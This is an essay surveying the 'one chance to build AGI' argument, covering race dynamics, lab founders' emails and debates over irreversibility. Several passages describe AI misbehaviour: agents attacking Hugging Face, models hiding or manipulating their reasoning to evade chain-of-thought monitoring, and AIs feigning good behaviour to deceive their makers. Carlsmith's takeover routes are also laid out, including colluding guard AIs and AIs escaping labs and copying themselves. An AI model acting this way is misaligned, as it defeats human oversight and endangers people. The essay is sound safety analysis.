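# Is There Only One Chance to Build AGI Well? Arguments from Irreversibility and Winner-Take-All Competition

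## What the one-chance argument claims

The one-chance argument is the view that humanity will get only one chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) well. AGI means AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, although the companies trying to build it define it differently. Two worries motivate the view. The first is that the people who build AGI may get something important wrong and be unable to fix it. The second is that whoever builds it first may gain a lead that nobody else ever closes, so the winner's values (or the machine's) could shape how everyone lives from then on. Writers often conflate these worries, but they rest on different assumptions, and a person can hold either one without the other.

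People who accept the one-chance argument think that AI, at some level of capability, will break two patterns common to most technologies. The first is that people can learn from failures, as engineers do when they find out why a bridge fell down and build the next one differently. The second is that a company can succeed without being first to market. A company that is second to sell telephones, for example, can still sell many.

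### Basic terms

People usually have in mind a level of capability beyond AGI called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of this debate's vocabulary, defined it early on in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. A chess computer doesn't meet this definition because it does only one thing. Bostrom also excluded the scientific community, which he thought was too loosely integrated to count as an intellect, since nobody can hold a conversation with it.

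Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is called continuous if it happens in many small steps and discontinuous if it happens in one leap. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. An outcome is irreversible when no later decision can undo it without unacceptable harm. For example, a government could perhaps stop a rogue program by shutting down every power station in the country, but few people would accept the harm that would do.

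A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder, human or AI, take control of the world if it chose to. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the LessWrong essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. How large the lead must be depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Writers disagree about whether the definition should include willingness to use the power. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires a plausible political will to use it, because a weapon nobody would ever fire gives little advantage. The older sense, which covers ability alone, suits the one-chance argument better, because the worry is that once a system or a government is able to take over, everyone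 else's safety depends on what it decides to do.

### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. At some point an AI, or the people who control one, will be able to take power that nobody can take back.
2. Whoever reaches that point first can stop others from following.
3. Failures before that point teach too little about how to get through it safely.
4. If one developer holds back, another will go ahead.

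The claim about irreversible power draws on Bostrom's idea of a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine would each qualify. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

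Today, the rest of the world puts limits on bad governments. A state that ruins its economy falls behind its neighbours. Some of its people leave, foreign ideas get in, another state may invade, and the example of a better-run country encourages reformers at home. If one authority governed everywhere, there would be nothing outside it to correct it. The result would be lock-in, meaning that the values or rulers in place at one time stay in place indefinitely. Lock-in does not require a disobedient machine, since a perfectly aligned system that served a small group of owners could lock in their rule just as firmly. Bostrom had already listed this in 2003 among the ways the project could go wrong.

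If three companies became able to take over within a few months of each other, each might check the other two. The premise about first movers rules this out because, in Bostrom's account, the leader uses its technological superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes this in its working definition, under which the holder can stop all others from developing technology stronger than its own while continuing its own development. This doesn't require open war, and the essay gives the example of a treaty that sets up one international AI project and punishes any country that defects, which would give the project's leaders the same advantage. When one party can shut out the rest, the contest is winner-take-all, meaning that the first to finish gets nearly all the gains.

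The third premise, about learning, is distinct from irreversibility. The first critical try is the first occasion on which a failure of alignment would leave nobody able to try again, but that does not mean the try will probably fail. People sometimes succeed at very hard things the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have practised in safer settings that resemble the real one. The third premise adds that such practice will fall short for AI, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) treats as a separate claim in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. A system too weak to take over may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it is strong enough, in which case its developers will have learned little about how it behaves when it could take over.

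The fourth premise concerns how others behave, and it can apply to companies within a country or to countries. A numerical example in Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shows how much the case for rushing depends on this premise. Suppose two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If humanity survives, the country that built it first leads the world. When the rival is certain to rush, rushing looks better for you on both counts. But suppose extinction risk falls to 10% if both countries go slowly. Rushing against a patient rival then adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for a larger say in whatever world survives.

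Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and the compromise world that follows if both sides go slowly at *m*. If its rival is patient, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*m*, so holding back is better whenever *m* is above roughly 0.56. A country that thinks the compromise even three-fifths as good as its own victory should therefore rush only if it expects the rival to rush. Under the argument's premise, it does expect that, so a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still see no point in slowing down alone.

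### Why the premises pull in opposite directions

The premises that failure is final and that experience with weaker systems is a bad guide favor caution. If both are true, it is sensible to wait, test for longer and go ahead only with strong grounds for confidence. The other two premises, that the winner can shut everyone else out and that somebody will press on regardless, favor speed, because a developer who waits leaves the outcome to the competitors least willing to do so.

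A developer who accepts all four therefore has no comfortable option. Going fast makes an uncorrectable mistake more likely, while going slowly makes it more likely that someone else makes the mistake, or avoids it and takes control. One possible compromise is to race ahead and then use the lead time for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But a company that is six months ahead has only six months to spend this way, and if several companies race to build a lead, none of them may get far ahead.

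In national politics, the argument for speed usually concerns China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues roughly, before questioning the idea, that if the United States wants the future to reflect its values, it has to develop sufficiently powerful AI before its geopolitical rivals do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind this reasoning for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this. They argue that three dangers follow. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the other side's data centres before the project is finished. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces is also a mortal danger to the country that built it if that country loses control of it. And if the builders do keep control, the few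 people in charge gain power at home that democratic checks and balances were never designed to contain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it extremely dangerous, and that states which hold them should prefer a verifiable agreement.

People have also argued for hurrying on grounds other than competition. Bostrom's 2003 paper says that the first superintelligence will quite possibly be "unrivalled" and that the entire future may depend on the choice of its initial goals, yet it ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. Once it exists, it could help deal with other threats, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. If those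 weapons came first, people would have to survive them and then face superintelligence as well.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say there is only one chance to build AGI well differ in what they mean, mainly in how long they think the chance lasts.

In the strongest version of the argument, the one chance lasts only a moment. A single system goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence before anyone can respond, and everyone has to live with whatever goals it has at that time. In 2003 Bostrom thought that the transition might take "a matter of days rather than years". At that speed, the premise about first movers needs little extra support, since even a rival a month behind would be too late to catch up. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* links this picture to a time when some theorists expected AI to consist of explicitly written code, which a program could improve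 without a long training process. Extrapolating from today's language models, the essay estimates that reaching strong superintelligence will take months to years.

A middle version replaces the moment with a window of a few years. Developers release many systems and correct many errors during that time, but their decisions and those of their governments have unusually lasting effects, and the opportunity later closes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models), has described such a window. In January 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei on a "critical period" that was very likely to fall within the next several years. By September Amodei was hoping that a slowdown might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, in a passage The Indian Express quoted in *Anthropic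 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. People can believe in such a window and still think that the result depends on their choices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

The weakest version of the argument weakens only the claim about speed. People lose control gradually, with no leap or obvious deadline, until they can no longer reverse the process, and they might not notice when they pass that point. Carlsmith describes one route, in which many AI agents seek power separately, with no shared plan, faster than people can contain them. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability* that a project can unfold continuously, with many small recoverable errors, and still allow only one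 try overall.

Moving from the strongest version of the argument to the weakest keeps most of the reasons for caution but removes much of the reason for haste. A gradual loss of control may have no winner, so the premise about first movers matters little in that version. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about states. If military capability improved slowly, other countries could run their own projects and keep rough parity, so the case for racing depends on something close to a leap in capability.

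### Origin of the idea

The idea of a leap goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes the passage in full and suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario. Good also thought building the machine was urgent.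 His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the statement that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea in the 1990s, and from about 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned that unchecked superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Bostrom was meanwhile working on permanence. In a November 1998 mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) discussed a "singleton hypothesis" but admitted he was still looking for a really good definition of "singleton". His 2005 note defined the term and stated the hypothesis that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely than not. A singleton could be good, and might prevent arms races that separate powers cannot stop, but Bostrom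 compared it to having all one's eggs in one basket.

*Superintelligence* connected the explosion and the singleton. An explosion could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, which the project (or its machine) could use to form a singleton. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book (2014), people's one advantage would be getting "to make the first move". They would need to make that move well. According to *Reason* magazine's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Bostrom expected a working superintelligence to resist attempts to change its final goals, so its makers would get only one chance to give it the right ones.

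By late 2026, Good's feedback loop had become a practical concern for the people running AI companies. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei believed recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call. If any version of the one-chance argument is right, these companies may have only a few years to act on it, and they are still competing with one another.

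## What AI developers say they believe

The people who run AI companies have often explained why they build a technology they describe as dangerous. Most of these explanations are public statements by people with a company to promote, so emails they expected to stay private are a useful check. Many emails from OpenAI's founders became public after Elon Musk, who helped start the company in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI published more of them, and a LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, puts them in order.

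### Fear of the wrong winner

In the earliest email of the collection, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build AGI, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

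A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest kind of future. In the same email, he proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious.

The founders were less sure that the first AGI would win everything. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker in which he suggested that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which comes close to denying the premise about first movers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, took a sudden takeoff more seriously. In January 2016 a correspondent had sent Musk a blog post against publishing AI research openly. Sutskever agreed with the post that if takeoff was sudden,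 and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. By July 2017 he thought that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, an overnight experiment might carry "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". This is a clear example of the version of the argument in which the one chance lasts only a moment.

That summer the founders were planning a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted initial control of it. He expected his control to dilute quickly, and he hoped for a board of twelve to sixteen people in case the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might choose to keep it whatever he intended now. OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the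 future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, but they saw no sense in guarding against it with a company that would let Musk create one. Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this power struggle as central to the later court case.

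The letter assumes that whoever controls the first AGI could hold power that nobody else can take back. This could happen even if the AGI obeyed its controller, and the letter barely mentions alignment. Brockman raised the danger of misalignment in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race. OpenAI made a public promise to that effect in its Charter that April.

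DeepMind's founders had a different remedy for the same worry. Hassabis told McDowell (2026) that his pitch to investors in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine*. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood beside the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, because he saw DeepMind as "the new Manhattan Project". According to a passage from the biography quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis assumed that "a 'singleton' scenario provided the best shot at safe AI". He imagined a group of elite scientists working on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre.

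This plan is attractive because a project with no rivals can take its time. Musk, viewing it from outside, wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Both men seem to have believed that the first project to succeed would have extraordinary power, but they disagreed about whom to trust with it. Fear of a permanent winner led to a second project. Mallaby relates that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a safety meeting and then backed OpenAI as a competitor. To people who had hoped for a single project, he writes, OpenAI's founding was "the Fall".

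Hassabis now talks more about rivals than about a single project. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules for AI had to be international, since otherwise "you'll get nations competing", and that the world seemed to find this very difficult. He told Fortune (April 2026) that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race. He has also asked for a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier labs, according to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. These statements fit the premise that nobody will hold back alone, but they could hold even if the winner did not keep everyone else out.

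### Building what one fears

Anthropic's founders started the company out of concern about safety, and it then became one of the leaders in the AI race, so it has more to explain than most companies. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a reason for building large models that doesn't depend on beating competitors. Anthropic holds that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers may need such systems to study them. Some safety methods work only on large models, and methods that work on today's models may behave differently at greater scale. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that proving it will also require large models.

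Anthropic admits that safety labs face a hard trade-off. Their research must not speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but if they are too cautious, they will end up studying systems far behind the ones that matter. Anthropic also warns that rapid progress may set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they can't trust, and that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift".

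Anthropic's position on the premise that failures teach too little is mixed. It divides the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, according to how hard it proves to make AI safe. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system more capable than people, and developers must not build one. But these scenarios "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created". Anthropic's entire research programme nevertheless relies on experiment and correction. That makes sense in an intermediate scenario, where Anthropic thinks its work can do the most good. In a pessimistic scenario, it plans to collect evidence of the danger and warn others, which assumes that it can find the evidence in time.

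Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, makes a different complaint in his notes on *Core Views on AI Safety*. He found no discussion of incentives in the document, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found no account of how Anthropic's behaviour would affect other labs. The second omission matters a good deal here because if a safety-minded company at the frontier makes its rivals go faster, it brings the dangerous moment closer for everyone, including itself.

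Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in January 2026 with a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei counts among the main risks both AI systems that develop goals of their own and large actors that use obedient systems to set up a global totalitarian state. Either could be irreversible. He recommends countering the second with strict export controls on the hardware that advanced AI needs. Such controls make most sense if a country's lead over others is worth having and possible to keep. Amodei thus comes closer than Anthropic's 2023 document to the premise about first movers, at least for states.

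### Jakub Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*

OpenAI's chief scientist gave the fullest recent account of this dilemma in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 6 September 2026). Based on OpenAI's internal results, he expects that AI could keep improving at its present speed until it reaches recursive self-improvement. OpenAI directs its research towards that goal because he believes it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He gives nearly the same reason for the company's search for more computing power from about 2017, and the founding emails support this. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed the best results every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, which would give it a chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

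Pachocki adds that he does not think a great acceleration, especially in the short term, is the right choice for researchers as a whole. He is a participant in the situation he describes, in which each lab has a reason to accelerate even though all of them might be better off if none did.

He is alarmed mainly by what OpenAI doesn't understand about its own models. Developers grow an AI system more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. Large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and their results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. A system can also become very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything.

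Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it was given. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when somebody is trying to mislead it. The hard part of value alignment is generalisation. As systems get smarter, they work in settings less like those they were trained in, and their makers need them to keep human values whether or not they think anyone is watching.

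Developers mostly use two methods to get there, and he finds a weakness in each. One is to reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. His example is the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. They respected a boundary against manipulating people but otherwise went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The other method is to build on the good patterns in the text a model first learns from. But enough later training on very hard objectives can wear these patterns down, until the model bends its well-meaning thoughts to suit the goal.

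OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this safeguard less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

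This is fairly strong support for the premise that experience with weaker systems is a poor guide, since it comes from a lab with better access to the evidence than almost anyone. But Pachocki doesn't fully accept the premise. He wants automated researchers to work on alignment as well, and labs to build the safety case for each stronger model step by step, which would be pointless if nothing carried over from one model to the next.

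He considers defence the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he writes that the "idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them.

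Pachocki holds the middle version of the one-chance argument, in which the window lasts a few years. He worries that people may lose control of the future and that a few people with a very large computer may gain extreme power, but he doesn't predict that the first lab to automate its research will shut out the others. His argument for keeping up assumes only that a lab behind the frontier has little influence over what happens there.

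### Warnings from colleagues

Two days after the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he was leaving his job as a researcher at Anthropic. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the post, in which Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He evidently believes that a mistake could be final. He presents the race as a choice by the two companies and thinks neither is acting responsibly, which leaves little room for the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway.

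Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and stayed at the company. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was not clearly on the way to one.

Neither researcher relies on the idea that one company will win, but government officials rely on it much more. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the same week that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". He stated the two premises that favour speed almost without qualification, and didn't mention what either country might lose control of.

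### People who reject the argument

Some developers have thought all this far-fetched. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's fears "hysterical". He said that machines would always remain subservient "unless we really mess something up", and that disease and violence were much more likely to cause disasters. On this view, AI will never be in a position to take power, so the other premises hardly matter. He was talking about systems far weaker than today's.

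Mallaby, who has spent years among the believers, accepts that AI is dangerous but rejects the idea of a single winner, which he calls especially prevalent in Silicon Valley. Even if AI started writing better AI, he argues, people would still have to build the data centres and power supplies, settle the legal arrangements and fit the system into the work of one law firm after another. He concludes that the United States has more room to make deals with China than its officials think. OpenAI has also moved some way from the idea that AGI will arrive all at once. In 2025 it said it expected AGI to come in many steps.

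### Whether the warnings are marketing

Sceptics suspect that companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. In September 2026, the New York legislator Alex Bores made a related charge, that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His charge is about conduct, and it could be true even of people who believe what they say. The emails offer some evidence of whether they do believe it.

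OpenAI's founders had some concern for appearances in 2015, even though they had no product to advertise and were writing to each other. Altman wanted Musk's support, and Musk saw "a lot of value" in having the public root for them. In the same email where Brockman wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed more work on safety among the ways to keep it. Brockman appears to have believed in safety and also seen it as useful to OpenAI.

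The letter about an AGI dictatorship is better evidence of sincere belief, because Sutskever and Brockman risked a great deal by sending it. They knew they might lose Musk, and he did threaten to withdraw his money. They also confessed, as people who are posturing rarely do, that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their decisions and had kept them from pressing the question of control.

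Resigning also requires a sacrifice, but Coxon's resignation is much stronger evidence of Coxon's own beliefs than of those of the colleagues who stayed. Alex Turner also resigned from Google, after he tried and failed to stop it from letting the US military use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that Hassabis obtained a pledge against military use when DeepMind joined Google, and that the pledge no longer stands. A person could resign over military use without believing any of the four premises.

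Statements such as Hubinger's and Pachocki's fall somewhere in between. Companies rarely advertise that they have no plan for the central safety problem, but a warning that a product may soon surpass its makers can impress investors. Pachocki may also have had a narrower purpose. The LessWrong commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* says that, before setting out his full position, he had rushed to correct misunderstandings of leaked changes to OpenAI's models, to keep those misunderstandings from starting a race to the bottom on monitoring.

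This makes it hard to believe that the fear was invented for marketing. The reason given for racing deserves more suspicion. In May 2015 the rival cited was Google. By July 2017 Musk was warning his co-founders about China, and in 2026 an American official gave China as the reason for not pausing. The competitor changed, but the speakers still concluded that their own side should keep building. That could be because there really is always another competitor. The reviewer of Mallaby's book suspects instead that China is "a rationalization for pursuing a competition that they want for less noble reasons". When Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he did the research despite his fears about it, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

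Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they are convinced that badly managed AI could end the world. The frontier labs probably attract such people too, so agreement among their staff is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its work on AI might have biased its view of how fast AI would progress.

Sincere insiders can also be badly wrong. In the email about waking up to AGI, Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, by the end of the next month. Neither happened. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI did later raise far more money.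 Four years later it released ChatGPT, and Hassabis told Mallaby that this was war, although OpenAI's founders had once feared that his lead was unbeatable.

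## The argument that a mistake could not be undone

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for longer than almost anyone that a failure of alignment would be final. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list, which he admitted was disorganised, of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He attributed most of the danger to the need to get alignment right on the first critical try. He thought the problem could be solved with repeated attempts. If people could jump back four years each time an AI destroyed everything, he wrote, they would work out within a century which ideas succeed. He also set a low standard for success, and would have settled for an AI that could do some decisive piece of engineering with a less than even chance of killing a billion people.

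He argues that developers can learn only from mistakes they survive, so every experiment has to use a system too weak to kill everyone. Developers can't stop at weak systems, because somebody else will eventually build a strong one. So whatever makes the first strong system behave well must carry over from weaker systems into conditions where nobody has tested it.

Some problems may also appear too late for anyone to practise on them. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to fool its makers. If this kind of deception comes about midway in the order in which alignment problems naturally appear, roughly half of the problems will first appear after AIs have begun deceiving their makers.

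Many readers took Yudkowsky to mean that experiments were useless. He replied on 4 May 2026 with an exasperated essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). The essay's claim is narrower than the one his critics had attacked. He calls a project one-shot if a large enough failure ends it, even when the people running it can retry many of its parts.

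### The Viking lander

Yudkowsky's first example is Viking 1, a NASA lander that reached Mars in July 1976. Nobody could repair it in person, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. By 1982 its batteries were wearing out, and that November engineers sent it instructions for charging them differently. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that the new instructions overwrote the part of the computer's memory that held the directions for pointing the antenna at Earth. The antenna turned away, and the lander could no longer receive the commands that would have turned it back.

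The lander had originally had two working command receivers, but one had failed, and the other worked only through the steerable antenna. In January 1982 engineers had also programmed the lander to start transmitting by itself if it heard nothing for about two months. This would have helped if the remaining receiver had broken, but not with the antenna misdirected, because the lander would have transmitted through the same antenna. Engineers worked out where the overwritten numbers had probably pointed the antenna and spent about four months trying to reach the lander, at one point sending thirty commands every twenty minutes. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that the engineers had probably lost contact for good.

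(Yudkowsky gets two details wrong. He dates the update to 11 November and has the antenna pointing at an orbiter, but Mudgway gives 19 November, and engineers had switched off the last Viking orbiter two years earlier. Neither slip affects the argument.)

Before that day, mistakes in communicating with the lander had usually done little harm. Ground stations tried to collect its data in 34 sessions in 1982, and the mission continued after the one that went badly. An observer who inferred that the mission could survive communication errors in general would have committed what Yudkowsky calls a "fallacy of composition", which means assuming that a whole has a property because its parts have it. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe as often as it likes, but its founders can't start the company again from the beginning if it runs out of money. France could lose many skirmishes in 1940 without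 losing the war, but once German troops had broken through the Ardennes forest, French generals couldn't go back to 1929 and build their border fortifications differently.

He makes this charge against people who answer the one-chance argument by pointing out that developers will test and fix many AI systems. Developers will do this, but it doesn't settle whether the whole project can survive its worst failure, so the charge seems fair to that extent.

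The example also shows that whether a mistake can be undone depends on what counts as the project. Viking 1 had finished its main mission in 1976, and NASA lost an old spacecraft that it had hoped to use until 1994. NASA's engineers could still learn from the mistake, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction.

### What irretrievability leaves open

A failure can be final and still be very unlikely. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but people drink bottled water without worrying because it is almost never poisoned.

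One commenter on *Irretrievability* asked whether the label adds anything, since every extinction is irreversible. Another answered that a critical try is an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid heading for Earth mostly imposes a time limit. If the first mission to deflect it fails, people may still be able to launch another if there is time. A misaligned superintelligence, however, could stop its makers from trying again.

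The label therefore gives some information about the kind of problem people face, but not about how likely they are to fail. To estimate that likelihood, one has to ask how AIs might become able to take over and how well people will have prepared.

### Carlsmith's four cases

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he describes four ways of reaching that point.

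In the most familiar case, a single AI could take over without help from any other, so disaster requires only that it tries. The way to prevent this is to keep the rest of the world strong relative to every individual AI, by spreading AI-driven power widely and continually improving defences. Carlsmith doesn't regard this case as inevitable, and he thinks people should aim to keep any single AI from ever reaching this position. An intelligence explosion would make that much harder, since one system might become far more powerful than the rest before anyone could respond.

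The obvious way to contain a powerful AI, however, is to use other powerful AIs. A company may need one superintelligent system to understand what another is doing, and a country may need AI to protect its networks from AI hackers. The guards could then join the system they are guarding to seize control, which is Carlsmith's case of a coordinated takeover. People could delay this by relying less on AI agents as guards, for example by using simpler tools whose behaviour they can verify, and by keeping AIs from planning together in private. Carlsmith thinks these measures might work for AIs somewhat more capable than people, but finds it hard to see how they would work for much stronger ones. If development continues without slowing, he expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to coordinate a takeover.

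AIs might also seek power separately but within a short period. A war or a natural disaster could tempt many of them at once. One AI's rebellion might encourage others to join, because they wanted a share of the gains or because they expected people to tighten controls afterwards. Cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent this, so Carlsmith considers it harder to avoid than the coordinated case. It does require a coincidence of timing, which would be very unlikely if all the AIs had to act at the same instant. The main defence would be a society that could recover from several attempts at once.

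Finally, AIs might seek power separately over a long period. One might escape from a lab and copy itself onto servers in one country, and six months later an unrelated AI might do the same elsewhere. If people don't fully regain control after each escape, the losses could add up until they have no control left. A world that can fail this way is especially fragile, because the AIs' choices need only be loosely related. But people also have more time to prevent this failure. They need to notice each escape and finish dealing with it before the next one.

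Yudkowsky's argument is easiest to picture in the single-AI case, where there might be something like a launch day. In the other cases, the critical try could begin without any new model, when companies give existing AIs another job or connect them to another network. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening, even with only one AI. A company that planned to be especially careful at the critical moment might therefore miss it.

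### Do experiments teach enough?

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is the best-known reply to *AGI Ruin*. Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complained that Yudkowsky often went from there to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot, because they had toy models of alignment failures to study and standards still to meet for understanding the inner workings of AI systems.

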